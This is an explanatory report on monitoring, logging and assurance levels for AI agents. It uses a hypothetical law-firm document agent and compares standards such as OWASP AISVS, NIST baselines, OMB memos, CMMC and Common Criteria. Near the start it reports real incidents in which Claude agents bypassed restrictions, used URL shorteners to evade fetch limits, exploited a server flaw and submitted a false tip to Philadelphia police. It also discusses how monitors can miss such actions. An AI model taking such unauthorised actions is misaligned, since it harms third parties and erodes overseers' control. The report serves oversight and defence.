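By this account, the scan missed the incident because it never examined the January transcript, so even a monitor with a perfect detection rate would have missed it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Claude reviewed 2.3 million transcripts for each incident, far more than people could read.

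Finding all four incidents again is only a modest test of the search. A search with a 47% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about one time in twenty. The four were also alike in that the same partner had built all the evaluations, so finding them is weaker evidence about incidents that arise in other ways.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases that the company considers much less severe. They don't contradict the result of the wide search, which concerned incidents at least as serious as the first four. Anthropic groups them into four categories:

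- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data protected by a token or a fee
- using services that shorten web addresses to get around limits in the tool Claude uses to fetch pages

US government agencies run some of the websites involved. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and withheld the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

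According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic found the cases during a review of its models' activity that it began in July. Сизов sees this as evidence that the company didn't know enough about what its software was doing in real time.

The best-documented case is a false tip about a murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Claude filled in and submitted the page's form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

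The police learned of this on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, which is why it had never reached them. They had held an independent record of the action all along, but had no reason to connect it with an AI agent. The spam marking, not an intervention by Anthropic, kept the harm small. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports their complaint that Anthropic hadn't informed them for months.

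The delay of more than two months includes both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it then took to report it. If the review began in July, Anthropic could have found the tip at any point between then and early October. Better monitoring would shorten only the time before discovery, and a rule on how quickly to notify the people affected would shorten the rest.

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by suspending live web access in all its internal tests. According to Сизов, the suspension will last until the company is confident that it can control its agents. Anthropic is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely and has notified each government agency involved. Cutting off the web prevents a repeat in those tests, but it doesn't improve the chance of detecting a similar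 action by an agent that still has access.

### What developers publish about their monitors

Some monitoring at Anthropic happens before an action takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors the company's test environments for models that aggressively probe the environment, try to escape from it or unexpectedly get internet access. When the classifier detects an attempt, it blocks the tool call before any harm occurs, ends the task and alerts a person. It would not necessarily have stopped the false tip, because that task involved real webpages and internet access was expected.

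OpenAI has published figures for a system that monitors the coding agents its staff use. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that the system covered tens of millions of trajectories, or records of agents' work, in five months. No trajectory from real use triggered an alert at the highest severity level. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, and members of OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed them.

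| | Anthropic's wide search | OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Activity examined | About 481 million transcripts | Tens of millions of trajectories in five months |
| Passed on for review | 9.2 million, to Claude | About 1,000 moderate alerts, to people |
| Most serious findings | Four known incidents found again, no others as severe | None at the highest severity in real use |
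| Timing | After the event | After the event |

OpenAI's monitor raises at most one alert per 20,000 trajectories, or about seven a day, which a small team can read. Many of these alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke bad behaviour. But a low number of alerts could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor rarely detects it when they do.

Reports from OpenAI's employees provide better evidence about detection. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported through internal channels, and it found others too. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were only ten, a monitor that missed a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of flagging them all. Employees also report only what they notice, so both they and the monitor could miss an action that looks like ordinary work.

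None of these figures is a detection rate, which would require knowing how many harmful actions there were. The developers at least report the volume examined, so a reader can judge how much reading the alerts require. A company that reports only that it "monitors all agent activity" does not disclose that volume.

### What NIST found missing

There is no accepted method for a firm to compare its monitoring with somebody else's. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), draws on three workshops and 87 papers. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part in the workshops. The report covers any measurement of an AI system after it enters use, not only monitoring for harmful actions. It collects practitioners' opinions and doesn't test any monitors, and the workshops took place in April and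 May 2025, before the latest agents were released.

Participants wanted trusted standards for monitoring and didn't know of any independently vetted tools. One said it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how". The literature had the same gap and included a warning that the lack of standard metrics can produce misleading results. For example, two suppliers could both report 95% detection after testing their monitors on different incidents, and a buyer couldn't use those figures to compare the monitors.

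Several of the problems reduce the share of activity examined. For example, employees may use AI services through personal accounts, and organisations often can't see what outside applications do with their data. Rao and colleagues also list logging across distributed infrastructure as a difficulty. How often to monitor remains an open question.

Participants also worried that human reviewers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of the systems they monitor. They asked how reviewers should work alongside models that judge other models' output. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Without a plan, a firm could detect tx-23 within a minute and still leave the attachment in the newspaper's hands for days.

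Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, which makes it harder to bring in an outside monitor. False alarms also reduce privacy. In the example with a million actions, reviewers would read 9,999 harmless items, and at a law firm many of those could be clients' confidential papers.

### Testing with seeded incidents

When harm is rare, reading a sample of the actions a monitor didn't flag usually won't reveal what it misses. In the example, 10 of the 989,911 actions without an alert are harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including even one.

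A seeded incident, a staged action that looks harmful but isn't, is more efficient. It extends the seeded events used to test logging. For example, the firm could have the document agent email, without a grant, a dummy file marked "confidential" to an outside address that the firm controls. Passing this test requires more than a log entry, because the monitor has to raise an alert and a person has to recognise the problem and act on it.

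The tester should record when the agent sent the email, when the alert appeared, when somebody recognised the problem and when that person suspended the email tool. These four times would show whether the firm needs faster software or a reviewer who works weekends.

Suppose the firm stages 40 incidents over three months, ten of each kind.

| Staged incident | Alerts | Recognised by a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
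| Email to the wrong recipient | 10 of 10 | 9 |
| Attachment without a grant | 10 of 10 | 9 |
| File from another client's matter | 10 of 10 | 8 |
| Upload through a website | 6 of 10 | 4 |
| Total | 36 of 40 | 30 |

The monitor detected 90% of the test incidents, but the firm recognised only 75%. Because there were so few tests, the 95% confidence interval for the monitor's detection rate is wide, from about 76% to 97%. The firm also did worse on uploads than its overall rate suggests, recognising four incidents out of ten.

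The firm can't measure false alarms with seeded incidents, because all of them are supposed to raise an alert. It needs to run the monitor on ordinary activity and have people judge each alert. The few harmful actions the monitor misses in that activity would hardly affect the false-alarm rate.

### Exercises and the limits of staged tests

An exercise tests what people do after the alert. The firm could stage a leak on a Saturday night and see whether the engineer on call can suspend the agent, preserve the logs and reach the lawyer responsible. An announced exercise shows whether staff understand the procedure, while an unannounced one gives a more realistic measure of how long they take to respond. The exercise should continue until somebody has drafted the notice to the affected client, because the client may have to wait for the firm to tell it about the leak, as the police in Philadelphia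 had to wait for Anthropic to tell them about the tip.

The main weakness of all these tests is that testers can stage only incidents they have thought of. A law firm would probably stage leaks of confidential files, but not a false tip to a murder inquiry. A 90% detection rate applies only to the kinds of incident tested, and the rate for other kinds may be far lower. The rate also becomes less informative if engineers adjust the monitor until it catches the staged cases, so the tester should withhold some cases from them.

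Replaying records of real incidents makes a test more realistic. Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents would be good test material for another developer. But known incidents are those somebody found, so a test built from them favours the kinds that are easier to detect. Incident sharing is also patchy. Participants in NIST's workshops said that incident monitoring depended heavily on news coverage, and one paper in the review found that each incident database used its own criteria.

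Live tests can affect people outside the firm. A dummy email sent to a mistyped address could reach a stranger, and a staged upload could leave a file on somebody else's server. The false murder tip came from a test that ran on other people's websites. The firm should therefore use only recipients and websites that it controls.

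## Levels that set requirements and levels that measure maturity

The document agent's firm now has a long list of possible tests, from outside checkpoints to staged leaks. A client comparing suppliers would probably prefer a single grade, and several published schemes offer one. Some set requirement levels for a system's controls, and others set maturity levels for an organisation's practice.

To test each scheme, suppose a supplier has reached its top level, but the supplier's harness silently fails to log one action in ten. The agent sends 400 emails a month, so about 40 of them leave no entry. The entries for the other 360 are accurate, signed and safely stored. The logger never stops and has had the fault since its first day, so a chart of log volume shows no sudden drop.

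### OWASP's three levels for AI systems

OWASP is a non-profit that publishes free guides to software security. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, and each requirement has a level from 1 to 3. Version 1.0 is the latest stable release.

| Level | Controls | Where OWASP recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential | All AI systems, including internal tools |
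| 2 | Standard | Production systems, customer-facing AI and systems that process personal data |
| 3 | Advanced, against sophisticated attacks | Critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, high-value targets and regulated industries |

Each organisation chooses its target level according to risk, and OWASP suggests at least Level 2 for most production systems. Level 2 would be a sensible minimum for the firm because its document agent handles clients' confidential papers. The levels determine which requirements apply, not how thoroughly a tester must look for evidence, although OWASP describes them as indicating "the depth of security assurance". A tester could check each requirement for a Level 3 system as superficially as for a Level 1 system.

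Chapter 12 covers monitoring, logging and anomaly detection. Before June 2026, the logging requirements were spread over seven chapters. RicoKomenda (2026), in *feat(C12): consolidate logging requirements from all chapters into C12*, moved 12 of them into chapter 12, including three about agents:

- an audit record of the agent's identity, scope, authorization decisions, parameters and outcomes
- a record of every override command and every use of the kill switch, which stops the agent
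- a record of any event in which the agent modifies itself

Unlike the minimum record in the IETF's AIMS draft, the first of these would include an email's recipient and attachment, so an auditor could check the email against policy P-7.

The move also changed the numbering. The agent audit record used to be requirement C9.4.3, but in version 1.0 that number refers to rotating agents' credentials. A client whose contract requires "C9.4.3" could therefore get credential rotation instead of an audit record. OWASP recommends putting the version before the number, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3".

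The levels of individual requirements suggest OWASP's priorities. Some levels in the table come from the June change and others from an earlier draft, *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, which is partly in Japanese. OWASP revised the wording and numbering between drafts and may have revised the levels too, so contracts should use the levels in the published version 1.0.

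| Requirement | Level | Drafting stage |
|---|---|---|
| Log interactions with metadata such as time, user, session and model version | 1 | Earlier draft |
| Keep logs in an access-controlled store, with retention rules and backups | 1 | Earlier draft |
| Record where training data came from and who labelled it | 1 | June change |
| Protect the integrity of logs, for example with signatures or write-only storage | 2 | Earlier draft |
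| Keep unchangeable audit records of changes to models | 2 | June change |
| Require explicit approval, with an audit trail, for security-critical actions an agent starts itself | 3 | Earlier draft |
| Track versions of training datasets so that developers can go back to an old one | 3 | June change |

In the earlier draft, a Level 1 system could therefore have a log that any administrator could rewrite. The draft also kept the text of prompts and responses out of the log by default. At Level 2, it allowed full text only after a security-relevant event or with the user's consent and a legal basis. This protects the firm's clients, but it would make tx-23 harder to explain. If nothing flagged the email as suspicious when the agent sent it, the log wouldn't contain the conversation that led to it.

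### What "verify that" asks of a tester

The requirements begin with "Verify that", as in "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." They are written for a tester, who has to establish that the statement is true of the system, so a written policy on rotating credentials isn't enough. The tester might compare the credential an agent used in March with the one it used in April.

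The requirement doesn't specify how much testing is enough. For the agent audit record, one tester might check a single log entry for the five kinds of information, while another might have the agent perform a hundred actions and check the log for all hundred. Both could report that they had verified the requirement.

For every requirement, OWASP's research wiki describes the attacks and past incidents that the control guards against. It also gives audit steps, tools and evidence that a tester can use, and describes remaining gaps, such as immature tools and open research questions. The audit steps are the closest thing in the project to a verification procedure. But the wiki isn't part of the requirements, so a tester could report a result against the standard without using it.

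A client should also ask who did the testing. OWASP doesn't certify vendors, testers or software against the older web application standard on which AISVS is modelled. It presents AISVS as a resource for design, development, security assessments and procurement. A claim of "AISVS Level 3" on a supplier's website therefore comes from the supplier or a tester it hired.

Such a tester could miss the fault by picking 20 entries from the log and checking only their fields, since all 20 would be good. Having the agent send 20 emails and then looking for their entries would give the tester an 88% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9²⁰), assuming the harness drops a tenth of entries at random. With only three emails, the chance is 27%. AISVS therefore allows a careful tester to find the fault, but a system can reach Level 3 without anyone checking for missing entries.

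### NIST's low, moderate and high baselines

The US government has a longer-established set of requirement levels. SP 800-53B, a 2020 companion to NIST's control catalogue SP 800-53, sorts the catalogue's controls into three baselines. An agency first separately rates the harm that would follow if its system lost each of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Low impact means limited harm, moderate means serious harm, and high means severe or catastrophic harm. The highest of the three ratings decides the baseline. If a leak from the matter folders would be serious but a day without the agent would only be inconvenient, the document agent's system gets the moderate baseline.

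All three baselines require an organisation to choose events, record the basic facts about them, respond to logging failures, review the records, and protect and keep them. The higher baselines add these logging controls:

| Baseline | Additional controls | Example for the document agent |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Extra fields in records, automated review and reporting, correlation of different log stores, and control of logging limited to a few privileged users | Staff correlate the agent log with the gateway log |
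| High | Real-time alerts for chosen logging failures, warnings when storage fills up, cryptographic protection, storage on a separate machine, non-repudiation, and one combined, time-aligned audit trail | An engineer gets an alert as soon as the log store rejects an entry |

No baseline includes certain measures that would suit agents, such as write-once media, two-person approval for deleting logs, and shutting a system down when its logging fails. An organisation can add them, but a "high" system does not necessarily have them.

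The baseline depends on impact because controls cost money, and they bring the most benefit where a failure would do the most harm. This works well for decisions such as how often to back up a database. It works less well for agents, because the rating depends mainly on the information and services at stake, not on how much the agent does without supervision. One agent might only summarise the papers in a folder, while another could also email them to strangers. If a leak would be equally serious in both cases, both systems would probably get the same baseline, though the second needs much better records.

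Under the high baseline, the faulty harness would breach AU-12, which requires a record of every event of the types the organisation has chosen. Correlating the log stores could expose the breach if the gateway log is one of them and somebody looks for emails that appear in only one store. The real-time alert probably wouldn't go off, because the harness never tries to write the missing entries and so no write fails. How thoroughly an assessor tests any of this depends on the depth and coverage chosen separately under SP 800-53A, not on the baseline.

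### Where maturity levels come from

In the 1980s, the US Defense Department was buying large amounts of software from suppliers who often delivered it late and over budget. It funded the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Watts Humphrey and colleagues worked out how to judge suppliers by the way they developed software. The resulting Capability Maturity Model, which the institute released in 1991, has five levels. At the first level, initial, success depends on individual effort. At the second, repeatable, teams have a process that lets them reproduce earlier successes. At the third, defined, the process is documented and shared across the organisation. At the fourth, managed, the organisation also measures its process and products, and at the fifth, optimizing, it uses the measurements to keep improving.

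The model grades how an organisation works, on the assumption that better processes lead to better software. A supplier at the top level would find the missing tenth within a month if it counted the sent emails that had no log entry. If it measured only how quickly its staff close alerts, it could improve that figure for years without finding the fault.

### The federal event-logging tiers

The US government applied the idea to logs after the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders got into federal agencies through a compromised software update. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set four event-logging tiers for agencies in *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), a memo usually called M-21-31.

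The memo sorts logs by criticality. Criticality 0 means the most useful for detecting threats and 3 the least.

| Tier | Rating | Logs an agency must keep | Other main requirements | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EL0 | Not effective | Criticality 0 missing or incomplete | None | None |
| EL1 | Basic | Criticality 0 | Standard fields and timestamps, forwarding to a central store, protection of logs, plans for automated response | August 2022 |
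| EL2 | Intermediate | Criticality 0 to 2 | Published log formats, inspection of encrypted traffic, more access for the agency's central security team | February 2023 |
| EL3 | Advanced | All | Automated response, monitoring of user behaviour, central access to every required log | August 2023 |

Agencies had to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cheaper cold storage. At EL3, behaviour monitoring had to include "non-user accounts", meaning accounts that software uses, so it would have covered an agent with its own account.

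The rules for protecting logs, none of which appear in Article 12 of the AI Act, were unusually specific and applied from EL1. Agencies had to verify that logging was active, and set and monitor "traps" to detect interruptions in the flow of data. They had to back up current logs promptly, for example to write-once media, and check closed logs against their hashes periodically and whenever somebody opened them. If logging stopped unexpectedly, the people responsible had to receive an alert in near real time and find out why.

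The memo also gave agencies a second record of emails, because its examples of criticality 0 logs include email server logs that record each message's sender, recipients, subject and attachment names. An agency running the document agent would therefore have had to keep something like the firm's gateway log for a total of 30 months, whereas the AI Act probably doesn't require anyone to keep it. Attachment names identify files less reliably than the gateway's hashes, because different files can have the same name.

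An agency at EL3 would therefore have had everything it needed to find the 40 missing emails, in stores its central security team could search, but none of the tiers required it to compare the two records. The traps and alerts would not have helped, because the flow of entries never stops. A trap for unusually low volume would also have missed the fault, since the volume had been 10% too low from the start. Even a sudden loss of one entry in ten would be hard to see, because an agent that sends about 20 emails per working day might send 18 or 23.

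### What the 2023 count measured

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted how many of 23 agencies had reached each tier by the final deadline in August 2023.

| Tier | Agencies |
|---|---|
| EL3 | 3 |
| EL2 | 0 |
| EL1 | 3 |
| EL0 | 17 |

Twenty of the 23 agencies had missed the deadline, and 17 had not reached even the first tier. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) quotes GAO's explanation that too few staff, technical difficulties with logging, and limits on sharing threat information were hindering agencies' preparations for incidents. It also reports that the log data had become expensive to keep and that agencies needed new tools to make sense of it.

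To reach EL1, an agency and all its components had to meet every requirement of that tier. An agency that kept 99% of its criticality 0 logs was therefore at EL0, along with any agency that kept none, so the count of 17 agencies at EL0 doesn't show that they had no useful logs. The rule prevented a good average from concealing a neglected component, but it also meant that an agency could spend a year improving its logs without changing its tier.

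The three agencies at EL3 had met the requirements for log categories, retention and access, but their logs may still have been incomplete, because a missing entry within a category would not have lowered their tier.

### The replacement in 2026

OMB replaced the tiers on 22 May 2026 with memo M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026). It rescinded the 2021 memo with immediate effect because keeping vast quantities of data "without clear utility" had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The new memo has agencies focus on monitoring in real time and investigating after a compromise. An analyst quoted by CyberScoop questioned dropping the old rules before all of the new ones were in place.

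The new maturity model has five levels, from 0 to 4, and grades each information system on five elements. Level 0 means the system doesn't meet Level 1.

| Element | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets in the central inventory | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Inventoried assets with the required logs | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Baseline logging requirements with alerts | Under 50% | 50–70% | At least 70% | At least 95% |
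| Retention | 6 months retrievable | 12 months retrievable | 3 months searchable, 12 retrievable | 6 months searchable, 12 retrievable |
| Management of the logs | Stored | Encrypted in storage | Encrypted in storage and transit, and regularly hashed | Encrypted, with access only when needed and two approvals for disposing of old logs |

"Searchable" logs can be used immediately, while "retrievable" ones need some preparation, such as moving them out of an archive. A system's overall level is that of its weakest element, so a system with excellent retention but poor coverage is rated poorly. Agencies report the percentage of their systems at each level, which shows gradual improvement that the old tiers did not.

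The second coverage figure is a percentage of the inventory, not of all the system's assets, so the two figures need to be read together. At Level 4, the top level, the inventory can omit 5% of assets, and 5% of the assets in it can lack the required logs. A system at this level may therefore have those logs for only 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of its assets. By the same calculation, the minimum is 81% at Level 3, 64% at Level 2 and 35% at Level 1.

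These are also percentages of assets, not of events. An asset is a piece of hardware or software, such as the server that runs the harness. That server counts as covered if it sends its log to the central store, even if the log is missing one email in ten, so the faulty harness would not lower the score.

An agency could reach Level 3, the highest level with a deadline, and still break the memo's retention rule. The memo's baseline requires six months of searchable logs, while Level 3 requires only three, as Barmettler (2026) points out in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*. Barmettler's company, Swish, sells readiness assessments for the memo, but both figures are in the memo itself.

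The new levels are less demanding than the old ones in some respects. In 2021, even the lowest passing tier required agencies to check hashes, but hashing now first appears at Level 3. The new table also omits the requirement to send an alert when logging stops. The Logging Reference Architecture, technical guidance that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published on 20 August 2026, partly restores it. The memo obliges agencies to follow this guidance.

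Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* describes a checklist in CISA's guidance that covers whether logs are usable, timely and detailed enough, and whether an agency can detect that its logging has degraded. CISA also warns that a fully connected log source can be useless if its data arrives late or lacks important details. According to Barmettler, CISA expects agencies to log AI agents' decisions and actions, along with users' prompts, system prompts and model outputs.

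A check for degradation would miss the imaginary fault, because the harness has always lost one entry in ten. Another part of the guidance gives a better chance of finding it. Barmettler lists five questions for agencies to answer when designing their logging, including how they will validate that the capability is "complete, usable, and aligned to policy". An agency that took "complete" to include individual events could plan to compare the agent and gateway logs each week. If it took the word to mean only that every server is connected, its plan would look valid but the same 40 entries would still be missing.

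*CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026) reports that agencies had to submit their logging plans by 18 November 2026. The deadlines, counted from the publication of the guidance, are 18 December 2026 for Level 1, 16 February 2027 for Level 2 and 6 July 2027 for Level 3. Level 4 has no deadline. Until agencies report their results, nobody can tell whether the new levels are easier to reach than the old ones.

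### Levels that change the assessor

A higher level can also require a more independent assessor. NIST's moderate and high baselines, but not its low one, require independent assessors, who may still work for the organisation they assess. At its higher levels, the US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) for contractors may require an outside company or the department itself to do the assessment. The CMMC rules, in part 170 of title 32 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, took effect in December 2024.

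| Level | Information the contractor holds | Security requirements | Logging requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic information about federal contracts | 15 | 0 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified government information | 110 | 9 | The contractor or an accredited outside company, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | The same kind of information, in programmes at risk from the most capable attackers | 134 | 9 | The Defense Department, every three years, after an outside company has assessed Level 2 |

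CMMC's levels now set requirements and specify who checks them, but despite the name they no longer measure maturity. The first version, from 2020, had five levels and assessed how well contractors had established their security processes. In 2021 the US Department of Defense announced that it would cut the levels to three and drop the process requirements.

Those rules make a grade more informative. If the document agent's firm worked for a defence contractor and assessed itself at Level 2, the department would have the firm's word that it met the nine logging requirements. An outside assessment at the same level would mean that someone without a stake in the result had examined the evidence, although the contractor still chooses and pays the assessor. A senior official at the contractor must also affirm its compliance every year, and a false affirmation can lead to a claim for damages under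 the False Claims Act, which gives management a reason to check whether the affirmation is true.

The nine logging requirements come from NIST's SP 800-171. They include creating records, tracing actions to individual users, sending alerts when logging fails, and protecting logs. Alerts and log protection count for little in the scoring. A contractor that fails to send the alerts loses one point out of 110, and a contractor with at least 88 points can receive a conditional status and take up to 180 days to correct a gap of this kind.

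None of the 24 requirements that Level 3 adds covers logging. The government's assessors can recheck some of the Level 2 requirements, but they mainly examine the added ones. The most independent assessors in the scheme may therefore spend the least time on the log, and the faulty harness could pass at Level 3 because it passed the earlier assessment.

That earlier assessor has the best chance of finding the fault. The procedure includes checking that the system generates the specified audit records, which the assessor could do by taking 20 deliveries from the mail gateway and looking for each in the agent log. But the procedure also lets the assessor examine a sample of existing records and interview the people who manage them. Those methods could miss the fault, because the existing records would all be correct and the people would probably believe that the log was complete.

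## Levels that grade confidence in a claim

A CMMC assessor could find or overlook the 40 missing emails, depending on which of the permitted methods they chose. Assurance levels narrow that choice by setting how much evidence an assessor must gather before reporting that a claim is true, so a reader who knows the level has some idea how far to trust the report.

### Common Criteria and its seven levels

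The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. It has one catalogue of things a product can do and another of ways to check that the product does them.

In the first catalogue, class FAU covers logging. Under its basic requirement, FAU_GEN.1, a product must record every event on a list the developer specifies, and each start and stop of the logging itself. Each record must contain the time, the type of event, the outcome and, where applicable, the identity of whoever caused it. Other requirements in the class cover protecting records, reviewing them and handling full storage. The developer of a document agent could put "external email sent" on the list or leave it off.

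The second catalogue contains assurance requirements. According to Common Criteria India, these describe the measures that developers and evaluators take to make sure a product does what its developer claims. The seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) are ready-made packages of these requirements. The Common Criteria Users Forum's *What is an Evaluation Assurance Level?* lists them from "Functionally Tested" to "Formally Verified Design and Tested".

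| Level | Name | Main additions to the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Evaluators test the product against a description of its functions |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | They examine the basic design and repeat some of the developer's tests |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | The developer must test more thoroughly and control the development environment |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Evaluators read at least some of the source code |
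| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | The developer describes the design in a structured notation, and evaluators assume moderately capable attackers |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Evaluators assume highly capable attackers |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | The developer proves mathematically that the high-level design matches the specification |

Developers choose the functions and the EAL separately. A product could therefore have an EAL7 certificate for a log that records only failed logons. The certificate would give a buyer very good reason to believe that the log records failed logons, but not that it records emails.

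The harness that drops one action in ten would breach FAU_GEN.1 if emails were on the list of events it must record. Even at EAL1, an evaluator who sent 20 emails and looked for the entries would probably notice that some were missing. From EAL4, the evaluator might also find the cause in the code, such as a queue that discards entries when it is full. According to NATO guidance, inspecting a product's construction may take longer than testing it from outside but justifies more confidence. However, a certificate applies to one version of a product, and a harness that its developer updates every week would soon differ from the version the evaluators examined.

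### SLSA and the risk of forgery

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open specification for protecting software while developers build and distribute it. Its build levels grade provenance, a record of where, when and how somebody built a software package. Customers use the record to check that a program came from the published source code.

| Build level | What it requires | How hard the record is to forge |
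|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | There may be no record |
| 1 | A provenance record exists | Trivial, since the developer can write it |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | It takes a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from the developer's build steps | It takes a flaw in the service that most attackers couldn't exploit |

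A developer who writes and signs the provenance alone stays at SLSA level 1, whereas a firm can reach the top of the Integrity Strength scale by signing its own log. To meet an equivalent of SLSA level 3, the document agent would need a separate service to write and sign its log entries, using a key that neither the harness nor any code the agent runs could reach. A client would still have to trust whoever ran that service.

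SLSA can concentrate on forgery because missing provenance is easy to notice. The customer has the package and can refuse to install it without a record. If the harness never recorded an email, the recipient has the email, but an auditor of the agent log does not. Even at level 3, SLSA also requires the build service to make only a best effort to list the components that went into a package. A log built on the same model could therefore omit one email in ten even if it were almost impossible to forge.

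### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000, the standard for assurance engagements, has two levels, which differ in how much risk of a wrong conclusion the practitioner accepts. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to make that risk acceptably low and gives a positive opinion, for example that the March log was complete "in all material respects". For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and accepts more risk. The practitioner then words the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong.

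A hurried reader could take the negative form to mean that nothing is wrong. Suppose a practitioner giving limited assurance interviews the firm's engineers, reads the logging settings and compares the number of log entries in March with the number in February. The harness has failed to log a tenth of the emails since its first day, so the two counts look alike. The practitioner could truthfully report that nothing had come to their attention.

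If the practitioner had instead compared March's 360 log entries with the gateway's 400 deliveries, the fault would have been obvious, and ISAE 3000 would have required further work even in a limited engagement. This comparison takes minutes, so having the right second record can let a cheap engagement find more than an expensive one that lacks it.

The firm and the practitioner would also need to define "materially" in advance by agreeing on how many missing emails, and of what kind, would make the claim false. Accountants can usually ignore small errors, but a single missing email could be the one that leaked a client's file.

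### Four levels for auditing AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. The levels differ in how much the auditors can see, how long the audit lasts and how reliable the auditors' conclusions would be if the company tried to deceive them.

| Level | Access | Duration | Resistance to deception |
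|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a system through its programming interface, some internal information and interviews with key staff | A few weeks to a few months | Auditors largely take the company's word and can't detect intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | A partial view of the system's inner workings, safety documents, decision records, and staff in several departments | At least several months | Auditors can find negligence and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud |
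| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and decisions, with authority to examine anything | Several years | Auditors can find most concealment, unless somebody has compromised the monitoring or several parties collude |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus short-notice inspections, destructive tests of hardware samples and several independent audit teams | Continuous | Auditors can find deliberate deception by a well-resourced company, except by wholly new methods |

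Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

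For each level, the proposal lists what an audit cannot detect and what the auditors must assume. At AAL-2, they assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they assume that "monitoring works as intended" and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Readers can compare these assumptions with the risk they care about. For example, a client who suspects the law firm of hiding emails would get little reassurance from an audit that assumed the firm was honest.

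Higher levels also require auditors to be more independent. At AAL-1, auditors make standard disclosures of conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they must take a break between working for a company and auditing it, and they can't depend on one customer for too much of their income. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay them.

Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For instance, if the document agent gained a tool for uploading files to websites, an earlier finding that its log covered every route out of the firm would lapse that day, even if the certificate had not expired.

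### What these levels imply for logs

At AAL-2, auditors see samples of training and testing logs. At AAL-3, they get detailed logs and accounts of computing power, with cryptographic evidence of the accounts' origin. AAL-4 calls for tamper-evident logging across the company's infrastructure, using formally verified open-source tools.

Most of this concerns how a company trains and runs its models. The levels don't specify which of an agent's actions a log must contain, how many missing entries an auditor may tolerate, or how to test whether the logger still works. A high grade for the law firm's model provider also wouldn't cover the harness, because the provider doesn't control it. Assuming that it did would be what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which people apply an audit's correct conclusion about one part to the whole.

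The proposal's safeguards against omissions include random sampling of logs, comparisons between public and private documents, rewards for whistleblowers, and compute accounting. Random sampling can't reveal activity that the software never logged, but compute accounting could. Auditors add up the computing power used by a company's declared work and compare the total with what its chips supplied. A large unexplained remainder suggests an undisclosed training run.

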